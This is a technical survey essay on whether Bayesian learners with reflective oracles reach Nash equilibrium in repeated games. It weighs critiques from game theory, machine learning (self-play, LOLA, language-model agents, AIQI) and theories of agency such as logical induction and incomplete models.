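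The firms also need to share the same oracle. If the first firm's oracle gives the answers for A and the second's gives the answers for B, each firm confidently expects a match and both earn nothing. Repeating the game does not automatically fix this. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability measure is computable with respect to some reflective oracle, so knowing only that an opponent uses some reflective oracle does not rule out any strategy. A player's prior over the strategies computable with their own oracle may then contain no grain of truth.

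Nachbar anticipated the general point when he concluded that, if beliefs are learnable, consistency requires building "a certain kind of equilibrium assumption" into the strategies that players consider possible. This assumption need not be as strong as in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's beliefs may contain only the opponent's actual strategy, but he thought it was a substantial step in that direction. A shared reflective oracle is an assumption of this kind. Nachbar, Foster and Young were writing more than a decade before anyone had defined reflective oracles, so the objection follows from their arguments but is not one they have made about the oracle themselves.

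Defenders of the result can reply that players still have a lot to learn from experience, because the oracle does not reveal which programs their opponents are running. Players can also start with different priors, since the convergence proof only requires each prior to dominate the class. If a firm's competitor always chooses B, the firm will learn this and choose B too, whichever oracle it uses.

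Priors can even determine the outcome by themselves. Suppose the two firms play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gives probability $w$ to a competitor that reasons as it does, and the rest to competitors that choose A half the time regardless. If a reasoning competitor chooses A with probability $s$, the forecast for A is

$$ws + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w).$$

With $w = 0.1$, the forecast lies between 0.45 and 0.55 under every reflective oracle. This is above 1/3, so both firms choose A. The oracle can lead them to B only if $w$ is at least 1/3, because the forecast otherwise stays above 1/3.

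But the oracle's influence can grow as the firms correctly learn what kind of competitor they face. Each time a firm sees its competitor choose A, the odds in favour of a reasoning competitor double, because such a competitor was certain to choose A and the others had an even chance. After three rounds, $w$ has risen from 0.1 to about 0.47. If the oracle now has reasoning firms choose B in round four, the forecast for A drops to about 0.26, which makes B the best reply. Both firms may then abandon the better standard after three successful rounds, while other reflective oracles would have them stay with it.

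The reply is right that a shared oracle is a much weaker assumption than common knowledge of everyone's strategies, but it does not show that learning selects the equilibrium. Players who mostly face others like themselves can still have several consistent futures, and the oracle picks one of them.

Wyeth and colleagues write that Nash equilibria arise naturally in repeated games "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". When they consider whether the theory could apply to people, they call the common oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, since only one reasoner is involved. More speculatively, they suggest that people from the same culture, or the parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle.

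The idea of a common culture is close to economists' idea of a convention. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so players could in principle share one by running the same approximation procedure. But they would have to agree on the procedure, because different procedures can converge to different oracles. How a population comes to share such a convention is again a question about learning, and the grain-of-truth theorem leaves it open.

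### Learning in games without an oracle

Much of the research on learning in games after the 1990s avoided these problems by not requiring players to be Bayesian. In no-regret learning, players shift towards actions that would have earned them higher payoffs in the past. In a strong version, a player's long-run average payoff is at least as high as if he had replaced one of his actions with another every time he used it. If all players learn like this, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. These generalise Nash equilibria by allowing players to act on related signals, as drivers do at a traffic light.

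Players who best-respond to calibrated forecasts approach the same set. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, heads comes up in about 70% of the rounds for which the forecast was 70%. In both cases, the history of play coordinates the players, so they don't need a common device. However, the conclusion is weaker, because it concerns long-run frequencies and doesn't establish that anyone's strategy is close to a Nash equilibrium in a given round.

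Other researchers asked what players can achieve if each knows his own payoffs but not the others', and adjusts his play accordingly. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that a broad class of such deterministic adjustment rules cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. Random search can do better, as in a model that Foster and Young published the same year. Each player holds a hypothesis about the others' strategies, tests it against recent play, and adopts a new one at random if it fails. With suitable settings, the players are close to equilibrium most of the time. Nachbar cites this model as one in which players discard the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give them.

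Foster and Young's players somewhat resemble the Thompson samplers of Leike and colleagues, which also act on one hypothesis for a while and then draw another. The samplers need the oracle, but they handle a far wider range of games than the repeated games with known rules that Foster and Young consider, including games whose rules the samplers do not know. Twelve years before reflective oracles appeared, economists who were interested in repeated games and did not insist on Bayesian updating therefore already had a theory in which players reach approximate equilibrium without a common oracle.

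Nachbar required Bayesian players to be able to learn every strategy they consider possible. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that being able to learn optimal play is enough for convergence to Nash equilibrium. This weaker requirement is compatible with best replies in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

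*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes a limit of the approach in detail. Suppose a player commits to one action and the opponent plays a best response, choosing the one worst for the player if there are several. The impossibility remains in games where every player's highest payoff from committing in this way is below their minmax payoff. Kang, following Norman, calls these MM* games.

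In the standards game, a firm that commits to standard A gets 2 when its competitor responds. That is more than its minmax payoff of 2/3, so this is not an MM* game. In matching pennies, a player who commits to either side gets 0 when the opponent responds, which is less than his minmax payoff of 1/2, so matching pennies is an MM* game. Norman's approach therefore covers the standards game but not matching pennies.

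Kang applies this theory to agents built from language models. He treats them as players who draw a hypothesis from their current beliefs and respond to it, and proves that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games outside the MM* class. He also simulates five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. The results match the theory's predictions, including that agents who look only one round ahead generally fail to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. The proof assumes that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, which the reflective class provides.

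The comparison with Norman also shows that the reflective result adds most to game theory in matching pennies. In coordination games, a shared oracle can choose among equilibria, but a Bayesian alternative works without a shared oracle. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, and the reflective class gives Bayesian players consistent beliefs there, which Norman's approach does not. The players must still have computable payoffs and let the same oracle break their ties.

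## The case from machine learning: an existence proof without a usable algorithm

For machine-learning researchers, a theory of players who learn about one another is useful if someone can build the players. Leike and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their results can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". This is technically true but little help to a programmer, because nobody can tell how close a given approximation is. No machine-learning critic is known to have argued this at length in print, so the case rests on the construction itself and on what researchers have built without it.

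### How the search works

At stage $k$, the search from the 2016 paper gives each of the first $k$ queries a provisional answer, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It tests these answers against what the programs do, backtracks when it gets stuck, and converges to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues call each list of provisional answers a partial oracle.

There are $2^k + 1$ multiples of $2^{-k}$ from 0 to 1, so the number of candidates at stage $k$ is

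$$(2^k + 1)^k.$$

This gives 3 candidates at stage 1, 25 at stage 2, 729 at stage 3 and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ at stage 10. (Both the 2016 paper and its 2025 successor give two candidates at stage 1, but their definitions also allow the answer 1/2. The error does not affect the proof, which only needs the number to be finite.) Games with more than two actions have more candidates, because the oracle of Wyeth and colleagues needs a separate answer for each symbol. With three actions, stage 3 has $9^9$ candidates, or about 387 million, before further constraints exclude some of them.

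To check a candidate, the search runs each program for $k$ steps and responds to its oracle queries with the provisional answers. If a query isn't on the list yet, the run ends without an output.

Since the provisional answers are rounded, the check needs a safety margin. If the provisional answer is $a$, the program receives a 1 with probability $a - 2^{-k}$ and a 0 with probability $1 - a - 2^{-k}$, and otherwise stops without output. Leike and colleagues used half this margin, which is too small for a later step of their proof, and Wyeth and colleagues doubled it. Because of the margin, the check can underestimate how often a program outputs 0 or 1, but it never overestimates this for an oracle that rounds to the candidate. If a program already outputs 1 with a probability above its threshold, and the candidate's answer to that query isn't 1, the search rejects the candidate. It does the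 same for outputs of 0.

For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If its query is on the list at stage 10 and it finishes within ten steps, a provisional answer of 1/4 makes it output 1 with probability about 0.749. Since this exceeds 1/2, the answer should have been 1, so the search rejects the candidate. Only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass this check, and the correct answer is exactly 1/2.

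Each check is finite but soon requires a lot of computation. A program that runs for $k$ steps may flip up to $k$ coins, so the search may have to follow $2^k$ coin sequences for every program, or about a million at stage 20.

### Why nobody can tell how close the answers are

When a candidate passes at stage $k$, the search adds an answer to one more query and may adjust each old answer by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. All the adjustments after stage $k$ therefore add up to at most

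$$2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + \cdots = 2^{-k}.$$

If the search never abandons its current path, its answers at stage 10 are within 1/1024 of their final values, but nobody can tell whether it will abandon that path.

Suppose a query asks whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the program runs for a billion steps before it outputs 1. Until then, nothing distinguishes it from a program that never stops, so the provisional answer 0 passes every check. Once the program stops, the answer must be 1. Small adjustments can't turn a 0 into a 1, so the search has to go back to the stage at which it first answered this query, and may have to revise everything it has worked out since.

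A cleverer search would not remove this problem, because no reflective oracle is computable. Suppose some program $C$ could calculate an oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Then we could write a program $T$ that uses $C$ to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question "does $T$ output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" If the estimate is above 1/2, $T$ outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. $T$ uses no randomness and always halts, so it outputs either 0 or 1 with certainty. If $T$ outputs 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so $C$ returns at least 2/3 and $T$ outputs 0. If $T$ outputs 0, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $C$ can't exist.

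A program that queries the oracle avoids this contradiction because the oracle can answer at random, which makes the program's output random too. $C$ would replace the random answer with a fixed number, which $T$ could reliably contradict.

Leike and colleagues use the same idea to show that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Suppose a program could use any reflective oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt. It could then do so with the oracle that the search converges to. Whether the search will ever again change a particular answer by more than 1/3 is a question about whether an ordinary program halts, so the program could find out when that answer had settled. It could then read the answer off with the precision that $C$ was supposed to provide, which leads to the same contradiction. Some other reflective oracles do contain the solution to the halting problem, since any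 probability measure is computable with a suitable one, but a program can't rely on having such an oracle.

A program can approximate a limit-computable function only to "arbitrary but unknown precision", as Wyeth and colleagues put it. A computable error bound that shrank to zero would make the oracle computable, which is impossible.

The players have the same problem. Both papers prove that some limit-computable strategies converge to equilibrium in every computable game. For any one history, more computing time eventually brings a player's move probabilities close to the right ones. But a real player has to move after a finite time, and the history gets longer every round. The theorems don't guarantee that a player in round 1,000 has computed for long enough to handle that round's history. They therefore don't show that players who use the search's provisional answers will approach equilibrium,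 even if they compute for longer in each round.

### Oracles with a time limit

One remedy is to have the oracle answer questions only about programs that finish within a fixed time. Contributors to an online AI alignment forum have explored this idea as "resource-limited reflective oracles". A program with a time limit can only write queries of limited length, so the oracle only has to answer a finite set of queries. The answers can then come from a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with one player for each query, as in the 2015 method for finite sets. A computer can approximate such an equilibrium as closely as required.

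This makes the oracle computable in principle but far too slow to use. If the limit admits every program of up to 100 bits, the game has more than $10^{30}$ players. No known algorithm quickly finds Nash equilibria in general games, even those of moderate size.

A time limit can also bring back the grain-of-truth problem. To find a best reply, a player asks the oracle about a program that compares the values of two actions. This program must account for many possible opponents, each of which may use all the time allowed, so it can easily exceed the limit. If it does, the oracle need not answer correctly, and the best reply may fall outside the class. AIXI$tl$ has the same difficulty.

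There is no known implementation of a reflective oracle, with or without a time limit, and no known experiment in which learning agents used one. The theorem was strengthened in the nearly ten years after the first paper, but the practical approaches that Leike and colleagues hoped for in 2016 have not appeared. In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues describe computability theory as only a conceptual tool for solving a problem in game theory. They suggest mathematical questions for future work, such as which probability measures are computable with every reflective oracle.

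### What multi-agent learning uses instead

Machine-learning researchers have trained strong game-playing agents without solving the grain-of-truth problem. One common method is self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did in Go, chess and shogi. Self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games, where a player with an equilibrium strategy does not need to predict the opponent. In matching pennies, for example, a player who flips a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent.

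Simple self-play can still cycle through the same strategies. If the latest copy plays heads too often, the next one learns to exploit this, and a third learns to exploit the second. Researchers therefore often train an agent against a mixture of earlier copies, or average its strategies over time.

Self-play offers less assurance when players have to coordinate. In the earlier example, two firms each choose between technical standards A and B and earn nothing if they choose differently. If each firm trains its agent with copies of itself, one agent may learn always to choose A and the other always to choose B. Both do well in training but earn nothing when they meet. A shared reflective oracle rules out this mismatch by assumption, but firms that rely on self-play would discover it only after training.

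Other methods take account of the fact that the other agents are learning too. A well-known example is learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' strategies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if the other agent were going to stay as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

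$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big).$$

The second argument is the opponent's parameters after the opponent takes one learning step of size $\eta$ to increase its own reward. The agent can therefore choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what the opponent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperate, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents converged to the equilibrium.

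However, a LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, both are wrong, because neither models agents like itself. AIXI makes the same kind of mistake about other AIXI agents. In 2022, Timon Willi and colleagues tried to correct this by training neural networks to find mutually consistent learning rules. Like a reflective oracle, such a pair of rules is a fixed point, but it covers two learners in a particular game instead of all programs. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent rules can still move agents away from stable outcomes.

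Programmers can run and improve these methods, but the methods lack the general guarantee of the reflective-oracle theorem. Their developers accept errors in an agent's model of its opponents and test whether the agent still plays well.

### Language models as Bayesian players

Kang seeks a general guarantee for agents that already exist. He starts with online markets where AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf. Kang considers it impractical to give every agent the same additional training in strategic behaviour when competing companies develop their agents independently. A common reflective oracle would face the same difficulty. He asks instead whether ordinary language models can reach equilibrium in repeated games without special training.

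Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule and eventually play nearly a best reply to those beliefs along the path the game actually takes. The second condition is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's, whose players choose an exact best reply from the start. Kang weakens it because language models choose their outputs partly at random and often fail to maximise expected reward, so his players respond to a hypothesis drawn from their beliefs instead.

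The standards game, where a match on A is worth 2 and a match on B is worth 1, illustrates the difference. Suppose a firm gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that its competitor always chooses A, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it always chooses B. Choosing A has an expected value of 1.6, against 0.2 for B, so an exact maximiser always chooses A. A firm that draws a hypothesis chooses B with probability 0.2. Once the competitor chooses A, the second hypothesis is refuted, and both kinds of firm choose A from then on.

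Kang's convergence theorem assumes that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and that the game lies outside the MM* class. The prisoner's dilemma lies outside it because, with the payoffs used earlier, a player who commits to defecting gets 1 point when the opponent responds, which is no less than the player's minmax payoff of 1. The basic version of the theorem covers players who see all past moves and know the payoffs. Kang extends it to players who don't know their payoffs and see only their own noisy rewards, and who therefore draw a hypothesis about their payoffs as well as one about their opponents.

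A separate theorem covers agents that only predict the other players' next moves and respond one round at a time. These agents eventually play close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma that means defecting, since cooperation is worthwhile only if players consider later rounds.

Kang's simulations compare three agents built on Qwen 3.5-27B in games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to competing marketing promotions. The first agent is the model without any special procedure. The second predicts the opponent's next move before acting. The third draws a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and evaluates plans for the rest of the game against it. Predicting only the next move was often enough to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but reaching equilibria that depend on future rewards generally required planning for the rest of the game.

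This is evidence that a language model can follow the procedure in small games, but a weak test of the grain-of-truth assumption. In every match, both players used the same model and procedure, so each was relatively likely to consider strategies like the other's. By contrast, Kang is motivated by markets where agents come from different developers. The successful agent also needed an explicit procedure for forming hypotheses and comparing plans, though no further training.

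The support for Bayesian updating also has a gap. Kang cites findings that language models learn from examples in their input roughly as a Bayesian would "under stationary, repeated settings". But an opponent that is also learning changes its behaviour over time, so the setting is not stationary. A sufficiently rich set of hypotheses could include such opponents, but whether a language model has such a set is again the grain-of-truth question.

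Kang does not use reflective oracles to answer it, but assumes a grain of truth directly. His survey of Bayesian learning goes from Kalai and Lehrer to Nachbar and Norman and does not mention reflective oracles. The reflective class could justify the assumption for idealised players, but it would not show that a particular language model satisfies it.

### AIQI in theory and in practice

AIQI, the universal agent that predicts its future rewards without modelling its environment, is more closely connected to the oracle. Kim and Lee presented it in August 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where the original grain-of-truth paper appeared ten years earlier. They mention a reflective oracle as one way to satisfy their grain-of-truth assumption, but their experiments use a much simpler class of predictors.

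AIQI predicts its total discounted reward over the next $H$ rounds, so it gets the correct value for a prediction only after those rounds are over. It therefore uses $N$ separate predictors in turn, where $N$ is at least $H$. If $N$ is 4, the first predictor handles rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second handles rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on. By a predictor's next turn, AIQI has the correct value for its last prediction.

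Kim and Lee's theorem has demanding requirements even when the grain of truth is assumed. To come within 0.1 of the best possible value with a discount factor of 0.9, $N$ must be at least 104, and each predictor must distinguish at least 1,000 levels of reward. Each predictor then learns from at most one round in 104. The theorem guarantees that AIQI almost surely becomes nearly optimal eventually, but it doesn't bound how long this takes.

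Kim and Lee's implementation of AIQI replaces the universal class with context tree weighting, a fast method that averages the forecasts of many models, each based on a limited number of recent bits. They compared this program with an existing approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to model its environment and then plans by searching. The three tasks were a small version of poker, a four-by-four grid where the agent has to find a goal, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random.

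Kim and Lee ran each experiment with eight random seeds. The AIQI program ran for 100,000 rounds, but the program approximating AIXI ran for only 10,000 because its search made longer runs too slow. AIQI's settings were far from those in the theorem. It used 2, 4 or 12 predictors depending on the task, always with $N$ equal to $H$, although the proof requires $N$ to be larger. In two of the tasks it distinguished only nine levels of reward. With so few levels, the theorem's error bound would be greater than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

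The program also isn't guaranteed to have a grain of truth. AIQI's choices depend on statistics from its entire history, so models that use only a fixed number of recent bits generally can't describe its behaviour exactly. This may not matter much in easy tasks, where an approximate predictor is good enough. But only one agent learns in each of the three tasks, so the experiments can't show whether several AIQI agents would approach equilibrium without an oracle.

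## The case from other theories of agency: the wrong idealisation

Some critics also want a mathematics of idealised agents and accept that nobody can build a reflective oracle, but they think this idealisation removes the wrong difficulties. Real reasoners have limited computing power, so they are unsure about facts that follow from what they already know. Their world may also behave in ways that none of their hypotheses describes. These critics are close to the people who proved the theorem. Slides by Critch (2017) list reflective oracles among the highlights of MIRI's recent work, next to logical induction, a theory that addresses the first of these difficulties.

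### Facts that nobody has worked out yet

The $10^{50}$th binary digit of π is either 0 or 1, but nobody has the computing power to find out which, so 1/2 is a sensible probability for a 1. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires full confidence in everything that follows logically from one's certain beliefs. An agent with a reflective oracle never needs to guess, because a short program computes the digit and the oracle must answer a query about that program correctly, however long the program would run.

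The oracle is less helpful when a program might run forever. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample and outputs 0 if it finds one. We ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If a counterexample exists, the oracle must answer 0. If none exists, the program never stops, and the oracle may give either answer. So an answer of 1 would prove the conjecture, but an answer of 0 would leave it open. The answer wouldn't depend on the kind of evidence a real reasoner would have, such as how many numbers mathematicians have checked.

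According to a document from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, theorists study this uncertainty through logical sentences because logicians already have a large body of theory about them. That theory makes such sentences the simplest setting for toy models of reasoners with limited deductive ability.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Taylor and others proposed in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement proves true, and its current price is the statement's probability. The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The market sets its prices so that no trader with a limited budget can make unlimited profits.

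Suppose the market always charged 0.7 for shares in statements that some far-off digit of π is a 1, and about half of these statements later proved true. A trader who sold one share in each would earn 0.2 per share on average, and their total profit would grow without limit. The market is designed to prevent such unlimited profits, so it can't keep overpricing these shares, even though it sets each price before anyone has computed the digit.

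Defenders of reflective oracles can reply that the theory leaves out this uncertainty on purpose. Fallenstein and colleagues named the omission as the main limitation of their predictor in 2015. They were asking whether equally powerful agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another at all, which is easier to answer if the agents never run out of computing time. Logical induction is also only a theory of belief, so building an agent from it requires adding a rule for choosing actions.

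A second reply is that a program can approach the oracle's answers, since Wyeth and colleagues found a limit-computable class with the grain-of-truth property. But the program's provisional answers may be poor for an arbitrarily long time, whereas logical induction is a theory of how good provisional answers can be. The objection therefore remains serious for anyone studying reasoning under limited resources, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether consistent mutual beliefs are possible.

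### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

The other objection would remain even if agents had unlimited computing power. It concerns learning theory's realisable setting, in which one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) says that this setting is often unrealistic because it requires the environment to be simpler than the observer. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy linked the problem to embedded agency. A world that contains the agent is larger than the agent, so the agent's hypotheses can hardly include a complete description of it.

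Reflective oracles partly answer this, since a reflective predictor is one of its own hypotheses and can therefore handle environments as powerful as itself. But the convergence theorems for such a predictor assume that the true environment belongs to the reflective class, and an opponent with a different oracle may fall outside that class.

Learning theorists also have methods that assume nothing about the environment. These guarantee that the learner eventually forecasts about as well as the best of its hypotheses, even if all of them are false. Kosoy objects that such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, because a learner sees too few long stretches of data to test long-term ones. A Bayesian whose prior contains the truth avoids this problem, because once it has learned the right hypothesis, its forecasts for the distant future become reliable too.

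The online essay that called the 2016 theorem the most serious attack on the grain-of-truth problem gave three reasons for seeking another route. One was that all players must share an oracle. The essay described the uncomputability of oracles as the least important reason, because someone might plausibly find versions with limited computing power.

The remaining reason was that reflective oracles may be useful only in games. Predicting an equally powerful opponent is one case of reasoning about something too complex to simulate, and the essay's author expected a single general ability to cover all such cases. If games needed a special device, machines could surpass humans at physics and engineering but fail badly whenever they dealt with another agent. The author thought such machines possible but unlikely, and suspected that this objection would be the hardest to overcome.

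### Incomplete models and Bayes-Savage agents

An agent may notice regularities in another agent's behaviour even if it can't simulate that agent. The essay therefore proposed incomplete models, which are hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution, while an incomplete model is a convex set of them, meaning that any weighted average of distributions in the set is also in the set.

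A model of two bits might specify only that they differ. It rules out 00 and 11 but leaves the probabilities of 01 and 10 unspecified, so it contains every distribution that divides all the probability between these two. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Kosoy gives another example, in which a sensor with three possible readings shows a random one 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete model, and an agent can use it without any theory of what the sensor is observing.

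In the essay's universal prior, such models are programs that query an oracle, but this oracle has the opposite role to a reflective one. Its answers can be anything, and each program represents all the distributions that the possible answers would produce. For example, a program that reads one bit from the oracle and outputs it followed by its opposite represents the model in which the two bits differ.

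An agent with such beliefs can't simply maximise expected reward, because it has no single expectation. The essay's agents instead use a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, which minimises the largest possible regret:

$$s^* \in \arg\min_s\; \max_{\mu \in \Phi}\Big[\max_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(s')] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(s)]\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the incomplete model, $s$ is a strategy that may randomise, and $u$ is its payoff. The bracketed term is the regret, which is how much more the agent could have expected from the best strategy for $\mu$. The essay calls these agents Bayes-Savage agents.

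In the standards game, two firms earn 2 each for matching on A and 1 each for matching on B. If a firm knows nothing about its competitor and chooses A with probability $a$, its regret is $2(1-a)$ when the competitor chooses A and $a$ when the competitor chooses B. Its worst-case regret is smallest at $a = 2/3$. If the firm has learned that its competitor chooses A at least half the time, A is its best reply under every distribution consistent with this. The firm can then choose A with no regret, even though it doesn't know how the competitor decides.

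In longer games, an agent that reapplied the rule after every observation might abandon its original plan, so it has to fix its whole strategy in advance. The essay also did not prove a convergence theorem for games. If both firms know nothing and choose A with probability 2/3, they are not in equilibrium, since each would do better by always choosing A.

A follow-up post, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, replaced this rule with ordinary maximisation of expected reward, based on forecasts from a market like that of logical induction. An incomplete model might predict that a certain strategy will earn at least 1.5 points per round. If this is true, an agent that learns it and explores enough should eventually do at least as well as that strategy. According to the discussion below the post, this is "not really a Nash equilibrium", because each agent would do better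 only than a set of simple alternatives. The reflective-oracle theorem guarantees nearly best responses, but under much stronger assumptions.

In a 2017 paper, Kosoy proved that such a market works for forecasting. For any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions almost surely approach every model in the collection that is true of the environment. The models may need to satisfy some technical conditions, but the environment can be arbitrarily complex, and what happens next may even depend on the forecasts.

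The proof gives each incomplete model gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, but the forecaster gives the repetition a probability of only 0.6. A gambler can buy a share for 0.6 that pays 1 if the bit repeats, a certain gain of 0.4. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. The forecaster therefore can't keep offering such bets forever.

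MIRI announced that, unlike classical Bayesian inference, this approach lets an agent predict environments at least as complex as itself. Reflective oracles had already covered environments as complex as the agent, so the advance was in covering more complex ones. But the new forecaster was no easier to build. Kosoy proved that it exists using an extension of Kakutani's theorem, the same kind of argument that Fallenstein and colleagues had used for reflective oracles, and did not analyse how much computing time it would need. Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can learn and act when the truth may lie outside their hypotheses.

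### How a reflective predictor learns part of a pattern

In 2026, Kusum studied the rule that every even bit repeats the previous one. This rule is an incomplete model because it leaves the odd bits open. A reflective predictor can therefore learn from incomplete models too, even though its own hypotheses are complete probability distributions. Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a second predictor that corrects the first one's forecasts, and it also works for other kinds of correction.

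Let $\xi$ be the reflective predictor and $\nu$ any rival whose forecasts a program can compute from those of $\xi$. By dominance, for every sequence $x$ and every length $n$,

$$\sum_{t \leq n} \ln \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\leq\; (K + C)\ln 2.$$

A forecaster's log loss in a round is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The left side is the rival's total advantage in log loss, which can't exceed a fixed bound that depends on the length $K$ of the program that makes the corrections and on a constant $C$.

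If $K + C$ is 50, the budget is about 34.7. In the repeated-bits example, $\xi$ can then give a probability of 0.9 or less to the correct even bit at most 328 times.

Solomonoff's original predictor has no such protection. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane made its predictions of the even bits inaccurate infinitely often by using its forecasts to choose the odd bits. Anyone who tried this on a reflective predictor would eventually reach the limit on its total prediction error.

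For rules that give only a range for the probability of a 1, Kusum also bounds the total error. If $\xi$ forecasts 0.9 where the rule allows only 0.6 to 0.8, the rival forecasts 0.8, the nearest permitted value. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast of $\xi$ and the permitted range in round $t$. For every distribution $\mu$ that obeys the rule,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\leq\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

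where $K$ is now the length of a program that computes both ends of the range. With $K + C = 50$, the forecast misses the range by more than 0.1 in at most about 1,733 rounds on average, even over an infinite sequence. A similar theorem covers events that span the next $m$ bits, but its bound is more than $m$ times as large. For $m = 8$ and the same $K + C$, it is about eight and a half times as large.

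Kosoy's theorem allows much more general models, but it needs a forecaster designed for the chosen collection and gives no such bound on the total error. Kusum's theorem requires computable ranges but applies to a single universal predictor.

The same method connects reflective predictors with logical induction. Suppose $\xi$ gave a 1 a probability of about 0.7 in many rounds, but only 60% of those bits were 1s. A rival that forecast 0.6 in these rounds would have a log loss about 0.023 lower per round, so a budget of 34.7 would allow only about 1,500 such rounds. The rival has to phase in its correction near the edges of the range, because a program that can only approximate a forecast can't always determine which side of a sharp boundary the forecast is on. Using this precaution, Kusum proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, in the sense that its forecasts eventually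 match the observed frequencies in any range of probabilities it keeps using. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved related properties for logical induction. Kusum's predictor has an easier task, though, because it receives each bit before forecasting the next, while in a market in mathematical statements a proof may take a long time to arrive.

These results give the essay's author a use for reflective oracles outside games, in tasks such as classification. How much the oracle contributes depends on the rule being learned. The normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor already learns every computable rule that determines some bits exactly. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether it also learns rules that give only probabilities. Kusum settles this question only for the reflective predictor.

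The theorems also apply to some opponents outside the reflective class, although Kusum does not discuss games. Suppose a competitor consults a different oracle in odd rounds and repeats its last choice in even rounds. A reflective predictor would learn the repetition, and a firm using it could then match the competitor in every even round. The firm would still have no guarantee in the odd rounds, so the two firms need not approach equilibrium. Kusum's results cover only prediction, and no known work extends them to an agent that must choose actions with such partial knowledge.

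## The case that uptake was late: Google's work on embedded agents

Kosoy argued that a world is larger than any agent inside it, so the agent's hypotheses can hardly describe that world completely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, posted by a team at Google in November 2025, also starts from agents that are part of their world, but gives them hypotheses that describe all of it, including the agent. Reflective oracles ensure that one of these hypotheses can be true. The paper calls the reflective oracle a "landmark mathematical construction", and is the best evidence that the grain-of-truth result has reached machine-learning researchers outside its original circle. It appeared more than nine years after the 2016 theorem, so earlier applications may be scarce partly because the result took a long time to reach researchers who could use it.

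### Learning among learners

The team want AI agents to handle situations that mix cooperation with competition, such as economic or climate negotiations. The most impressive results in multi-agent training come from purely competitive or purely cooperative games, and the team regard robust learning with mixed motives as an unsolved problem.

They trace the difficulty to two assumptions in ordinary reinforcement learning. One is that the past is a good guide to the future. An agent improves its policy using data it has already collected, but if its opponents are learning too, those data describe opponents who have since changed. LOLA agents try to predict what an opponent will learn. But if every agent does this, each has to predict the others' predictions of its own predictions, and so on without end.

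The other assumption is that an agent is separate from its environment. An opponent's next move may depend on what it expects the agent to do, so the agent needs a model of itself as well as of the opponent to predict that move.

Kalai and Lehrer's work offered a way to avoid the regress, because their players come to predict one another correctly without working through the chain of predictions. This requires a grain of truth, and the team wanted one in a class that included every computable world, so they turned to reflective oracles.

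### Hypotheses that include the agent

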